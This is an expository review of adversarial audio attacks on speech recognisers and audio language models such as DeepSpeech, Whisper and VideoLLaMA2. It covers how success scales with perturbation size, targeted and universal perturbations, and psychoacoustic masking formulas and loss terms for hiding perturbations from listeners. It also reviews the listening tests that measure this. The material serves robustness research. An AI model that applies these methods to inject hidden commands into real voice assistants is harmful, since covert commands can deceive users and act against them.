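The successors to DeepSpeech and the first Whisper models are still sensitive to small perturbations. *TransferBreaker* tested four recognisers, including Whisper-large-v3-turbo, after further training on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Adversarial noise at an SNR of at least 27 dB raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, even though the researchers had made the perturbations on the public versions of the models, which lacked that further training. *TransferBreaker* describes the noise as a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in pauses. On Polish recordings, ordinary babble at 15 dB, with about sixteen times the power of the adversarial noise, raised the error rates of three of the recognisers by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

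### Where the curve flattens

Neekhara and colleagues measured success at five limits on the largest change to any sample. These are their results on recordings that they had not used to construct the perturbation:

| Largest change | Mean relative peak level | Success rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | 64% |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 82% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 95% |
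| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 111% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 107% |

Doubling the perturbation limit from 100 to 200 adds 6 dB and raises the success rate by 24 percentage points. Doubling it again, to 400, adds another 6 dB but raises the success rate by only 8 points, all of which are gained by 300. Raising the limit beyond 300 makes the sound more distorted without making the attack more successful.

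Some flattening is inevitable because a success rate can't exceed 100% and the last remaining recordings are the hardest to attack. But the mean character error rate also flattened, even though it can exceed 100% when a transcript contains more wrong letters than the original has letters. The procedure may have contributed, because it skipped any recording whose transcript was already more than half wrong and stopped once the success rate on a validation set reached a preset level. An attacker who continued past those points might have caused more errors with the larger perturbations.

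The point at which success levels off also depends on the recogniser. When Neekhara and colleagues tested the same perturbations, as files, on a recogniser of a different design, success was lower but still rising steeply at the top of the tested range, from 42% at a limit of 300 to 63% at 400.

The definition of success affects where the curve appears to flatten. For the WavLM recogniser, *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* counted a recording as a success if its word error rate reached at least 30% and had risen by at least 20 points. By that standard, the stronger attack succeeded on 3% of recordings at an SNR of 40 dB, 18% at 30 dB, 73% at 20 dB and 99% at 10 dB. Between 10 dB and 0 dB, the success rate could rise by only one more point, although the average increase in word error rate grew from 83 to 94 points. A stricter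 definition would have put the plateau at a lower SNR.

The success curve is shaped like a stretched S. It is nearly flat while the perturbation is too weak to change the transcript, climbs steeply over 10 or 20 dB, and flattens again once the attack succeeds on most recordings. Where the steep part falls on the decibel scale depends on the attacker's goal.

### Any error or a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and chose ten incorrect phrases at random for each. They then searched for the quietest perturbation that would make DeepSpeech output each phrase exactly. They succeeded for every pair of recording and phrase, with an average perturbation size of −31 dB. Because the success rate was 100%, the relationship between size and success has to be inferred from how the sizes vary around that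 average.

That spread also gives the success rate at each size limit. An attacker would have succeeded with only the few easiest pairs at a limit of −45 dB, and with nearly all of them at −15 dB. If the sizes were spread evenly around the −31 dB average, about half the attacks would have succeeded at that limit. Success rises from a few pairs to nearly all of them over about 30 dB, a factor of 32 in amplitude.

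Neekhara and colleagues' perturbation already spoiled 56% of transcripts at −42 dB, near the quiet end of Carlini and Wagner's range. They used one fixed sound for every recording, whereas Carlini and Wagner made a new perturbation for each pair of recording and target sentence. On DeepSpeech, then, targeting a particular sentence seems to have raised the required loudness more than using the same sound for every recording did, though the two teams used different search methods and different recordings.

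Making Whisper output a chosen phrase was harder than making it transcribe speech wrongly. Olivier and Raj tried to make it output one fixed command, again word for word. The English-only models did so for 76% to 100% of recordings at average SNRs of about 39 to 41 dB. The multilingual models did so for 53% to 82%, and for the largest of them the SNR fell to 26.6 dB. Each percentage is based on only 17 recordings, so one recording changes it by about 6 points and the ranking of the models by success rate means little. The drop in SNR among the larger multilingual models is a more consistent trend. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make targeted attacks harder, but the models also differed in size. They also found that the first unit of the output was especially difficult to change.

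Targeted attacks still work on more recent systems. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* used a different random target sentence for each recording and reported high segmental SNR for all the recognisers it attacked.

Some attack goals need only small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech output nothing with perturbations below −45 dB, quieter than almost all those that produced a phrase. Olivier and Raj found that a small perturbation could also disrupt multilingual Whisper, which identifies the language before it transcribes. Perturbations at an SNR of 45 dB made it misidentify the language, which caused errors in much of the transcription. The word error rate of Whisper medium exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little training data, and reached 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For English and Italian, which had much more training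 data, it rose by between 16 and 60 points.

### Long phrases and missing sounds

A longer target phrase requires a slightly larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each extra character increased the perturbation by about 0.1 dB, so 50 more characters would add 5 dB. The increase is much sharper when the text must fit into very little audio. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second of audio, and at that maximum the average perturbation was −18 dB.

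Longer originals, by contrast, were easier to turn into a given phrase. This may be because silence is easy to produce, so the attacker can suppress unneeded sounds in a long recording and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to create sounds that were never there. Music contains no speech sounds to reuse, and its average perturbation rose to −20 dB even after four times as many search steps. Carlini and Wagner could not establish with statistical confidence how much the lengths of the original and the target offset each other.

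Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, varied the target more systematically. They applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to an English and a German version of DeepSpeech, with 40 pairs of recording and target for each of four kinds of change:

| Target phrase | Success, English | Success, German |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, about the same length | 100% | 100% |
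| Different words, half as long again | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Different words, half the length | 100% | 100% |
| Original with one negating word inserted | 100% | 100% |

Each 97.5% reflects a single failure. In English, the attack could not turn "Poor Alice" into "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm", which is four times as long and has many sounds that the original lacks. Markert and colleagues conclude that an attack is harder and more likely to fail when the target needs many letters and sounds missing from the original. Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's explanation of why long recordings are easier to attack. It is also consistent with the limits of an earlier attack, Houdini, which could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original.

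Swapping a single phoneme, as in turning "can" into "con", probably needs far less distortion than replacing the whole sentence. Markert and colleagues made 21 changes of this kind in each language, too few for statistical tests, and their attack was poorly suited to the question because its loss function strengthens every part of the target, including the parts that the recogniser already transcribes as required. To avoid the same inefficiency, Carlini and Wagner used a loss that ignores letters once they are correct. This reduced the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB, but the resulting audio worked reliably only with a simpler decoder. An efficient attack should therefore gain more from phonetic similarity than an inefficient one, but these experiments don't show how many decibels quieter the perturbation can be when only one phoneme changes.

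Attacks on the German recogniser also used significantly quieter perturbations than attacks on the English one in three of the four rows. But the German recogniser was less accurate to begin with (a word error rate of 15% against 8%) and was trained on much less speech, so the experiment can't separate the effect of language from that of a weaker model.

### The price of a universal perturbation

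A universal perturbation is less effective at a given size than one tailored to a single recording, because the same direction has to work on many recordings. Olivier and Raj measured both kinds in their attack on Whisper's language detection. They trained a single 30-second perturbation on 70 sentences in seven languages and tested it on other sentences. At an SNR of almost 40 dB, it raised word error rates by 20 to 40 points in every language. The tailored perturbations were about 5 dB quieter and did far more damage in the languages with little training data.

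A universal perturbation still works much better than random noise. Neekhara and colleagues take this as support for the idea, from image research, that the boundaries between a model's possible outputs lie in similar directions around different inputs, so one perturbation can move many inputs across them. They reached a success rate of about 80% on new speech after learning from only 1,000 recordings, with the perturbation limited to 200.

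### Equal damage from very different amounts of noise

*SoundBreak*, published in January 2026, gives the clearest recent example of a perturbation's size not matching the damage it does. Its main target was VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos using their pictures and sound. The paper tested seven perturbations, each a ten-second sound that was repeated over longer recordings and added unchanged to every video. Six targeted different stages of the model's processing, and the seventh combined all six aims. The same sounds were then added to LibriSpeech recordings and tested on Whisper large-v2, which had not been used to create them.

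They measured distortion by scale-invariant SNR (SI-SNR), which ignores overall volume and so suits an attack that normalises the volume after adding the perturbation. With *x* for the carrier and *y* for the altered sound, both shifted to average zero, the rescaled carrier is

s = (y·x / x·x) x

and the score is

SI-SNR = 10 log₁₀ (‖s‖² / ‖y − s‖²)

If the perturbation is unrelated to the carrier, SI-SNR and ordinary SNR are practically the same.

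| Aim of the perturbation | SI-SNR | Correct VideoLLaMA2 answers turned wrong | Rise in Whisper's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less likely | −11.48 dB | 10.3% | 0.972 |
| All six aims together | −6.23 dB | 96.0% | 0.491 |
| Alter the output of the audio encoder | −1.77 dB | 89.1% | 0.959 |
| Reduce attention to the pictures | −1.02 dB | 18.7% | 0.100 |
| Randomise attention | 0.05 dB | 17.2% | 0.062 |
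| Increase attention to the sound | 0.33 dB | 56.2% | 0.047 |
| Alter internal states | 0.56 dB | 15.1% | 0.036 |

A rise of 0.972 means 97 more errors for every 100 words. The perturbation aimed at the audio encoder, the part of VideoLLaMA2 that converts sound into features, did almost as much damage to Whisper as the one aimed at the right answer. Its noise had 1.5 times the energy of the carrier, compared with 14 times for the perturbation aimed at the right answer. The extra 9.7 dB added 1.3 errors for every 100 words.

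Both are strong distortions. By comparison, Olivier and Raj's attack made Whisper large get a third of its words wrong with noise that had a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy. At an SI-SNR around 0 dB, the added sound is about as strong as the original. *SoundBreak* still describes this distortion as relatively low, partly because the altered sounds scored well on a similarity measure borrowed from image research.

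The paper concludes that speech recognisers respond mainly to a perturbation's size, since the weakest perturbations hardly affected Whisper and the strongest ruined its transcripts. Two pairs of rows contradict this. The perturbations at −1.77 dB and −1.02 dB are nearly the same size, yet one did almost ten times as much damage as the other. The combined perturbation at −6.23 dB had nearly three times the noise energy of the one aimed at the encoder but did half the damage. An appendix gives a more convincing explanation of the encoder attack, which is that it exploits structure in how models represent sound, some of which Whisper seems to share with VideoLLaMA2's encoder.

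The bottom four rows suggest that a perturbation optimized for the wrong target can cause fewer errors than random noise. These perturbations are about as strong as the speech and added between 4 and 10 errors per 100 words. In Olivier and Raj's experiment, white noise at the same level added 31 errors per 100 words for an earlier version of Whisper large. The starting point may explain some of the difference, because the researchers began their search from a recording of bells, whose energy is concentrated at certain frequencies and may leave more of the speech uncovered than white noise does.

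*SoundBreak* gives identical SI-SNR figures for its video and Whisper experiments. SI-SNR depends on the carrier, so the figures may describe the videos' sound rather than the speech given to Whisper. This uncertainty affects all the comparisons with Whisper.

### When a larger limit doesn't help

The loudest perturbation in *SoundBreak* turned only 10% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers wrong, the lowest figure in the table. It was found by a search of 300,000 steps on 2,000 examples. When the search used 10,000 examples, perturbations with the same aim succeeded in 2% of cases after 100,000 steps, 79% after 200,000 and 93% after 500,000. The low figure therefore reflects the limits of the search more than the model's vulnerability to loud sound.

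Attack success also depends on how well the attacker searches for a perturbation. A larger limit still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, but the search takes a different path under each limit and may get stuck on a worse perturbation. *SoundBreak* ran the encoder attack under several limits, stopping each run after ten rounds without improvement. Success rose unevenly, from 49.2% at a limit of 0.3 on the −1 to 1 scale to 51.9% at 0.7 and 73.5% at 1.0. Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, likewise found that success against an audio language model did not rise steadily as they allowed larger perturbations.

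## Why can perturbations of equal size sound so different?

Two perturbations with the same energy can sound very different because what people hear depends on a sound's frequency and on the other sounds around it. A hiss in a pause may be obvious, while the same energy close in frequency to a loud vowel may be inaudible. Engineers have used this for decades to compress audio, and MP3 files are small partly because the encoder uses few bits for sounds that listeners would not notice. An attacker can use the same calculations of what listeners would notice to decide where to add energy.

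### How the ear misses sounds

The quietest tone that a person can hear in silence depends on its frequency. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a standard approximation for this threshold in quiet. With the frequency F in kilohertz, the threshold in decibels is

A(F) = 3.64 F^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6 (F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 F⁴

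This gives hearing thresholds of about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 5 dB at 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency that a recording sampled at 16 kHz can hold. (Zero is a reference level, so some audible sounds have negative values.) A tone at 100 Hz therefore needs about 25 times the amplitude of a tone at 3,300 Hz to be audible.

A second sound raises the threshold for hearing the first. Someone who can hear a cat scratching at 10 dB in a quiet room might need it to reach 26 dB when a vacuum cleaner is running. The vacuum cleaner is the masker, and 26 dB is the masking threshold for the scratching.

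Masking is strongest between sounds of similar frequency because the cochlea, the sense organ in the inner ear, behaves like a row of overlapping filters that each respond to a narrow range of frequencies called a critical band. A faint tone in the same band as a loud one barely changes the filter's response. The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands, of which there are 24 between 20 Hz and 16 kHz. The bands widen as frequency rises, so one Bark covers about 160 Hz near 1,000 Hz and about 860 Hz near 5,000 Hz. A masking sound also hides sounds above its own frequency better than sounds below it.

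Masking also extends briefly before and after a loud sound. When the sound stops, the ear takes a tenth of a second or more to recover its full sensitivity, so faint sounds just afterward can go unheard. A loud sound can also mask a faint one that came a few milliseconds earlier.

A long enough pause in speech leaves a perturbation almost unmasked. A steady hiss may therefore seem to come and go, because listeners hear it in the gaps but not during the words. Quiet recordings mask perturbations poorly throughout, and Vadillo and Santana found that the loudness of the carrier affected how people perceived a perturbation.

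### Computing a masking threshold

A program can estimate the masking threshold of a recording at every moment and frequency. Qin and colleagues describe one way to do this, a simplified version of a method from audio coding and watermarking.

The program first cuts the carrier into overlapping frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at 16 kHz, and starts a new frame every 32 milliseconds. A Fourier transform gives each frame's strength at 1,025 frequencies about 8 Hz apart. The program converts these strengths to decibels and shifts them all so that the strongest is 96 dB.

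The program then identifies maskers, which are frequencies that are local peaks in the spectrum, lie above the threshold in quiet, and are the strongest component within half a Bark. It adds the energy of the two neighbouring frequencies to each masker's own to get the masker's level P.

Each masker produces its own threshold at every other frequency. For a masker at position *b* on the Bark scale and a second sound *d* Barks away from it, the threshold is

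T = P − 6.025 − 0.275*b* + S

The first three terms put the threshold several decibels below the masker itself. S describes how the effect fades with distance:

- for sounds below the masker (*d* negative), S = 27*d*
- for sounds above the masker (*d* positive), S = (−27 + 0.37 max(P − 40, 0)) *d*

The masking threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark at frequencies below the masker. At frequencies above a 70 dB masker, it falls by only 15.9 dB per Bark, and louder maskers make the slope gentler still.

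Finally, the program combines the individual thresholds with the threshold in quiet by converting them all from decibels to power, adding them and converting the sum back to decibels. The result is the global masking threshold, θ. The model predicts that people will not hear a perturbation that stays below it.

### The same noise in three places

Suppose a carrier contains one strong tone at 1,000 Hz, which is 8.5 on the Bark scale, with a masker level of 70 dB. An attacker adds a very narrow band of noise with a level of 40 dB. During the tone, the SNR is 30 dB whatever frequency the attacker chooses for the noise.

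At 1,100 Hz the noise is 0.62 Barks above the tone. The threshold there is

70 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.5 − 15.9 × 0.62 ≈ 51.8 dB

so the noise is about 12 dB too weak to hear. At 3,000 Hz it is 7.1 Barks away, where the tone gives no cover at all, and the threshold is simply the threshold in quiet.

| Position of the 40 dB noise | Threshold | Noise relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 Hz, during the tone | 51.8 dB | 11.8 dB below |
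| 3,000 Hz, during the tone | −4.6 dB | 44.6 dB above |
| 1,100 Hz, after the tone has long stopped | 3.0 dB | 37.0 dB above |

An attacker could almost quadruple the amplitude of the noise at 1,100 Hz during the tone, and the model would still predict that it is inaudible. That noise would then be much larger by every physical measure than the noise at 3,000 Hz, which is plainly audible.

### Keeping a perturbation under the threshold

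Qin and colleagues built the threshold into the quantity that their attack minimises, which has two terms:

loss = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α ℓ_θ(x, δ)

The first term measures how far the recogniser *f* is from transcribing the altered recording as the target phrase *y*. The second measures how far the perturbation rises above the threshold. In each frame it is

ℓ_θ = (1/K) Σ max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency *k*, on the same shifted decibel scale as the carrier, and K is the number of frequencies. Energy below the threshold costs nothing, however much of it there is. In the example, the noise at 1,100 Hz adds nothing to the penalty during the tone, and the noise at 3,000 Hz adds 44.6 divided by 1,025, or about 0.04.

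The weight α sets how much quietness matters relative to fooling the recogniser. The program raises α while the attack works and lowers it when the attack fails, which pushes the search towards the least audible perturbation that still succeeds. Qin and colleagues found it hard to start this search from a large perturbation, so they started from a small one, found under an ordinary limit on its largest sample. They then removed that limit so that the perturbation could grow freely under the threshold.

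The penalty is an average of decibels, so it is only a rough measure of audibility. A single whistle 45 dB above the threshold raises the penalty as much as 45 frequencies that are each 1 dB above the threshold, though the whistle would be far easier to hear.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their thresholds from MP3 compression and used them as a limit rather than a penalty. At every time *t* and frequency *k*, the change had to satisfy

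D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) + λ

Here D is the level of the change in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording, H is the hearing threshold, and λ is a tolerance. The program enforced the limit approximately, by making smaller adjustments at points where the change was already close to it.

The tolerance shows what it costs to stay inaudible. Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, with 72 speech recordings and measured the word error rate against the attacker's target text, so low figures mean a successful attack. They also measured the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the threshold. These are the results after 500 search steps:

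| Tolerance λ | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 93% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

An attack allowed to exceed the threshold by 20 dB still got about a third of the target words wrong, and with no such tolerance it mostly failed. Longer searches did better. In another test, with up to 5,000 steps and targets chosen to suit the length of the recordings, at most nine attempts in 100 failed at any tolerance tried, including zero. But each step can add noise, and Schönherr and colleagues advise attackers to accept a higher tolerance instead of searching for longer. Even at zero tolerance, some of the perturbation stayed above the threshold, because changing one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

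Timing also matters because the threshold rises and falls with the speech. When Schönherr and colleagues began by matching each sound of the target text to the moments of the recording that best suited it, the word error rate at a tolerance of 20 dB fell from 64% to 36%, and the average excess fell from 7.0 to 5.5 dB. Better timing made the attack both more successful and less audible, although attackers usually have to trade one for the other.

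The choice of carrier had a large effect. With no threshold in use, the excess averaged 4.9 dB for music and 10.1 dB for speech. Schönherr and colleagues suggest that speech needs a larger perturbation because the attacker has to obscure the words already there. *Hearing Without Noticing* (2026) goes further by combining an algorithm for selecting suitable music with a loss term based on what listeners pay attention to.

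### Why the threshold is only an estimate

A computed threshold depends on the playback volume, which the attacker usually can't know. Qin and colleagues set the strongest component at 96 dB, far louder than conversation. If that component is at 1,000 Hz, the formula allows noise of up to 69 dB at about 1,570 Hz, three Barks higher. Turning the volume down by 30 dB lowers the noise to 39 dB. But quieter sounds mask higher frequencies much less, so the threshold at 1,570 Hz falls further, to about 5 dB. Noise that was just inaudible at the original volume is now about 33 dB above the threshold, unless another component of the speech masks it.

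Long frames can also cause the program to treat audible noise as masked. Suppose a word starts abruptly near the end of a 128-millisecond frame. The program computes one threshold for the whole frame, and the loud word raises it. Noise spread evenly through the frame then counts as masked, though most of it comes too early for the word to mask. Designers of audio codecs call this fault pre-echo.

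The formulas also describe an average listener hearing simple sounds in a laboratory. Some people hear better than average, and speech is a more complicated masker than a tone, so researchers need listening tests to determine how well the method works.

### Listening tests of shaped perturbations

Schönherr and colleagues asked 30 people to rate recordings from 0 to 100 over headphones in a soundproof chamber, and excluded the ratings of three who failed the checks. Each of nine sets contained an original (speech, music or birdsong), an attack that ignored the threshold, and three attacks shaped to it with tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB. Listeners gave the lowest ratings to the attacks that ignored the threshold, and these ratings differed significantly from those of the shaped attacks. Listeners still usually preferred the original to the shaped attacks. The main exception was a recording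 of birds, where the shaped versions often scored about as high as the original.

SNR would have predicted how listeners ranked the shaped versions less well. Among successful attacks, SNR was highest (21.8 dB) at a tolerance of 20 dB and fell to 19.4 dB at zero tolerance. Yet listeners rated the zero-tolerance versions slightly higher on average, although only the difference from the versions with a 40 dB tolerance was statistically significant.

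Qin and colleagues compared shaped perturbations with those of Carlini and Wagner's method, which limits the largest sample. Both attacks always made the recogniser Lingvo output the chosen sentence. The researchers recruited 80 people online, excluded three who got obvious control questions wrong, and gave each person one of three tasks:

| Task | Unaltered recording | Shaped | Limited by largest sample |
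|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Picked the original as the more natural of two clips | – | 66% | 82% |

When people heard one clip on its own, the shaped recordings were statistically indistinguishable from clean ones. When listeners could compare both versions, they identified the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shaping therefore reduced the audible difference but did not remove it.

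Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, found a much larger remaining gap. They attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser with 50 LibriSpeech recordings and four target phrases. One version of the attack kept the perturbation's L2 size small, and another kept the perturbation under a masking threshold. They also made versions of both meant to survive room echo.

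The 25 listeners were colleagues and friends who took the test in a web browser. About two-thirds used headphones, and most were in quiet surroundings. Each person judged two recordings of every kind as clean or not clean, for a total of 50 judgements per kind. Later they said whether pairs of recordings were identical, and ranked the four attacks on the same recording by quality.

| Recording | Mean SNR | Rated clean | Judged identical to the original | Mean quality rank (1 is best) |
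|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 82% | 90% | – |
| L2-limited | 22.7 dB | 14% | 0% | 2.58 |
| Shaped | 7.1 dB | 36% | 44% | 1.18 |
| L2-limited, for rooms | 15.6 dB | 2% | – | 3.68 |
| Shaped, for rooms | 3.6 dB | 6% | 0% | 2.56 |

The shaped perturbations had about 37 times the power of the L2-limited ones, yet listeners rated the shaped recordings clean more than twice as often and nearly always ranked them best. The perturbations in the last row had about 80 times the power of the ordinary L2-limited ones, yet listeners ranked the two almost equally. Shaping lowered the SNR, as one would expect from a method that lets the perturbation's energy grow wherever speech covers it. The paper's abstract describes the SNR as improved, which contradicts these measurements.

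Still, listeners usually noticed something wrong with the shaped recordings, calling them clean in only 36% of judgements, compared with 82% for the originals. Shaping also gave no advantage when Ettenhofer and colleagues played an original next to its altered version and asked which was which. Listeners were right 80% of the time, whether or not the attack was shaped.

That tie is weaker evidence against shaping than it seems. If 44% of listeners hear no difference and guess, and everyone else chooses correctly, the expected score is 78%, close to the 80% observed. With the L2-limited recordings, everyone heard a difference, but a fifth of the answers named the wrong version as the original, so people can notice a difference without knowing which version was altered. By that stage of the test, listeners had also heard many examples and may have learned what to listen for.

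Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in 19% of clean recordings, and Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners didn't rate 18% of theirs as clean. The two groups therefore seem about equally suspicious of ordinary speech, which leaves their very different reactions to shaped speech unexplained. The masking model may be one reason. Noise-like maskers hide more than tones do, but Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a tone as a precaution. Ettenhofer and colleagues distinguished between the two kinds, which is more realistic but permits more noise. They also shaped the perturbation from the start, whereas Qin and colleagues began with a small one that already worked. The recognisers and the wording of the questions also differed, so we can't tell from these tests which difference mattered most.

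Masking also gives defenders something to work with, as *Dompteur* illustrates by removing sounds that people can't hear before the recogniser processes the recording.

### Large changes that sound natural

An attacker can also change how the speaker seems to talk instead of adding noise. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) alters prosody, the pattern of pitch, rhythm and loudness in speech. It regenerates the sentence with a generative model, keeping the same words and general voice, and searches for a prosody that makes the recogniser output the attacker's phrase.

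Measures based on samples are nearly useless for such changes. Yu and colleagues analysed recordings of a speaker saying "will you tell me why" in several moods. The word "tell" lasted 167 milliseconds in anger, 186 in happiness and 225 in sadness. A longer word delays everything after it, which makes these measures unreliable, just as delaying a whole recording does. People still hear an ordinary sentence because speakers constantly vary their timing and pitch. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual size limit with an automatic estimate of how natural the speech sounded.

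The attack made five recognisers, three of them commercial, output the target phrase an average of 85% of the time. It worked better when the original and the target shared more phonemes, which fits the earlier evidence that similar-sounding phrases are easier targets.

Yu and colleagues played short clips to 168 people who did not know the purpose of the study. The speech recognition part used four original clips, four with altered prosody and four made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Listeners rated quality and naturalness from 1 to 5 and typed what they heard.

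| Clips | Mean rating | Listeners' word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.77 | 2.2% |
| Altered prosody | 3.58 | 4.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 1.89 | 18.8% |

In a companion test with attacks on speaker identification, clips with altered prosody scored 3.61 and clips from an attack that added noise scored 2.17, compared with about 3.8 for ordinary speech.

The altered prosody clearly sounded close to normal, but the size of its advantage is less certain. The table included only four examples of each kind of clip, and the noisy ones may have been unusually bad. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners correctly transcribed the original words in every recording they heard, including those made with a version of the same Carlini and Wagner method. The 18.8% error rate for Yu and colleagues' examples suggests that they contained much stronger noise.

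The ratings also don't show whether people would notice the change. Listeners judged how good each clip sounded without having to compare it with the original. Someone who heard both would probably notice the different rhythm at once, and a friend of the speaker might find the delivery odd even without hearing the original.

Changes that resemble room echo, as in the attack by Chen and colleagues, also alter the whole waveform without adding a separate hiss. However, the evidence that these changes sound natural comes from automatic measures rather than human listeners, and one of those measures, SNR, was calculated against a recording that already had echo.

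## How often do listeners notice a perturbation that fools a model?

In published tests, listeners noticed perturbations that fool a model anywhere from almost never to almost every time. Loudness and masking explain part of this range, and so does the way researchers ask the question. Listeners can miss a change when they hear the altered clip once, but notice it when they compare the clip with the original.

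### Four ways to ask

In an ABX test, a listener hears the original and the altered recording in random order, as A and B, and then X, which repeats one of them. The listener has to say whether X is A or B. People who hear no difference will be right half the time by guessing, so a score clearly above 50% means the two recordings sound different. The test doesn't measure whether the altered recording sounds bad, or whether listeners can tell which recording was altered.

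A simple model converts the score into a rate of noticing. Suppose listeners answer correctly whenever they hear a difference and guess whenever they don't. If they hear it in a share *d* of the trials, the share of correct answers is

p = d + (1 − d) / 2

and therefore d = 2p − 1. A score of 60% corresponds to hearing a difference in 20% of trials, and a score of 75% to hearing it in half of them.

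In naturalness and quality tests, listeners rate one clip at a time, often on a scale from 1 to 5, without hearing the original. This is closer to real life, because the victim of an attack rarely has a clean copy. But people differ in how much noise they will attribute to a cheap microphone, so the ratings mean little unless the test also includes unaltered clips.

In a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), listeners switch freely between several versions of a recording and score each from 0 to 100 against the original. One version is a hidden copy of the original, and another, the anchor, is deliberately poor. Anyone who gives the hidden copy a low score is probably not listening carefully. MUSHRA measures how much worse one attack sounds than another, so it suited Schönherr and colleagues' comparison of masking tolerances. But Vadillo and Santana point out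 that engineers mainly use it for audio of middling quality and have other tests for very small flaws.

Finally, researchers can play a clip and ask an open question, such as "Did you hear anything abnormal?" The answers show what people notice when they don't know what to listen for. A "no" is harder to interpret, because the listener may have heard a faint crackle and thought it normal.

How the clips are prepared can also affect the result. In an early ABX test from *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018), eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs and were right 54% of the time. But the researchers had rebuilt all the recordings, including the originals, from spectrograms. That process can leave artefacts, which may have masked the perturbation.

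### Why comparison finds more than casual listening

In a side-by-side test, both versions contain the same hiss, echo and microphone faults from the original recording, so any difference must come from the perturbation. Listeners also don't have to decide how much noise is abnormal.

Qin and colleagues' listeners could barely tell audio with masked perturbations from clean audio in single clips, but 66% picked out the original when they heard both versions. By the formula above, they heard a difference in about a third of the pairs. Comparison stops helping once a perturbation is loud enough. When Qin and colleagues tested masked attacks designed to survive room echo, 83% of listeners heard noise in a single clip, against 6% for clean audio, and 89% identified the original in a pair.

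*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) argues that ABX is a stricter test than an attacker needs to pass, because in its scenario a person checks a recording for the right voice and words without a clean version to compare it with. The study still ran an ABX test, limited to 25 comparisons to avoid tiring listeners, and the answers of about 20 people did not differ significantly from guessing. A side-by-side test is more realistic when listeners know the original well, as with a hit song.

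### Vadillo and Santana's experiment

The most direct test of the usual size limits used a small network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes. Ten are commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", and the other two are silence and unknown words. The network converts the sound into frequency features, then uses two convolutional layers to detect local patterns and a final layer to determine the class.

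Vadillo and Santana made five universal perturbations for each class, each from a different set of 1,000 recordings. They built each one by adding up small changes that pushed individual recordings into a wrong class. They then tested the most effective perturbation for each class on new recordings. It changed the network's answer for 84% of "no" recordings, 80% of "go" and 50% of "left", but only 19% of silence. These rates rose when they scaled the perturbations up.

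Outside the silence class, at least 89% of the altered recordings in every class met the usual −32 dB limit, even though the noise was relatively much stronger in their pauses. Vadillo and Santana's web page of sound examples gives the level for the whole clip and for the background alone. One perturbation measures −40 dB overall but −19 dB in the background. Another meets the limit at −32 dB overall but measures −7 dB in the background, which is higher than the −9 dB background level of an example that fails the limit at −25 dB overall.

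Eighteen people who had no part in the research then listened to the results. Each heard 12 clips one at a time, about half of them altered, and for each clip named the command and rated how natural it sounded. A rating of 1 meant a clearly artificial noise, 3 meant "not sure", and 4 meant that any noise probably came from the microphone or the surroundings. Each person then did six ABX trials. Vadillo and Santana sorted the carriers into three levels by average loudness and assigned six listeners to each level.

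Listeners named the right command in 94% of clips, so the perturbations hardly interfered with understanding. Overall, listeners gave a 4 or 5 for naturalness to 65.5% of the clean clips and 33% of the altered ones. The gap was much wider for quiet carriers, with 86.9% of altered clips and 14.7% of clean ones rated 1 or 2. For loud carriers, altered clips received a 4 or 5 more often than clean clips did.

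The ABX results followed the same pattern:

| Carrier | Correct answers | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

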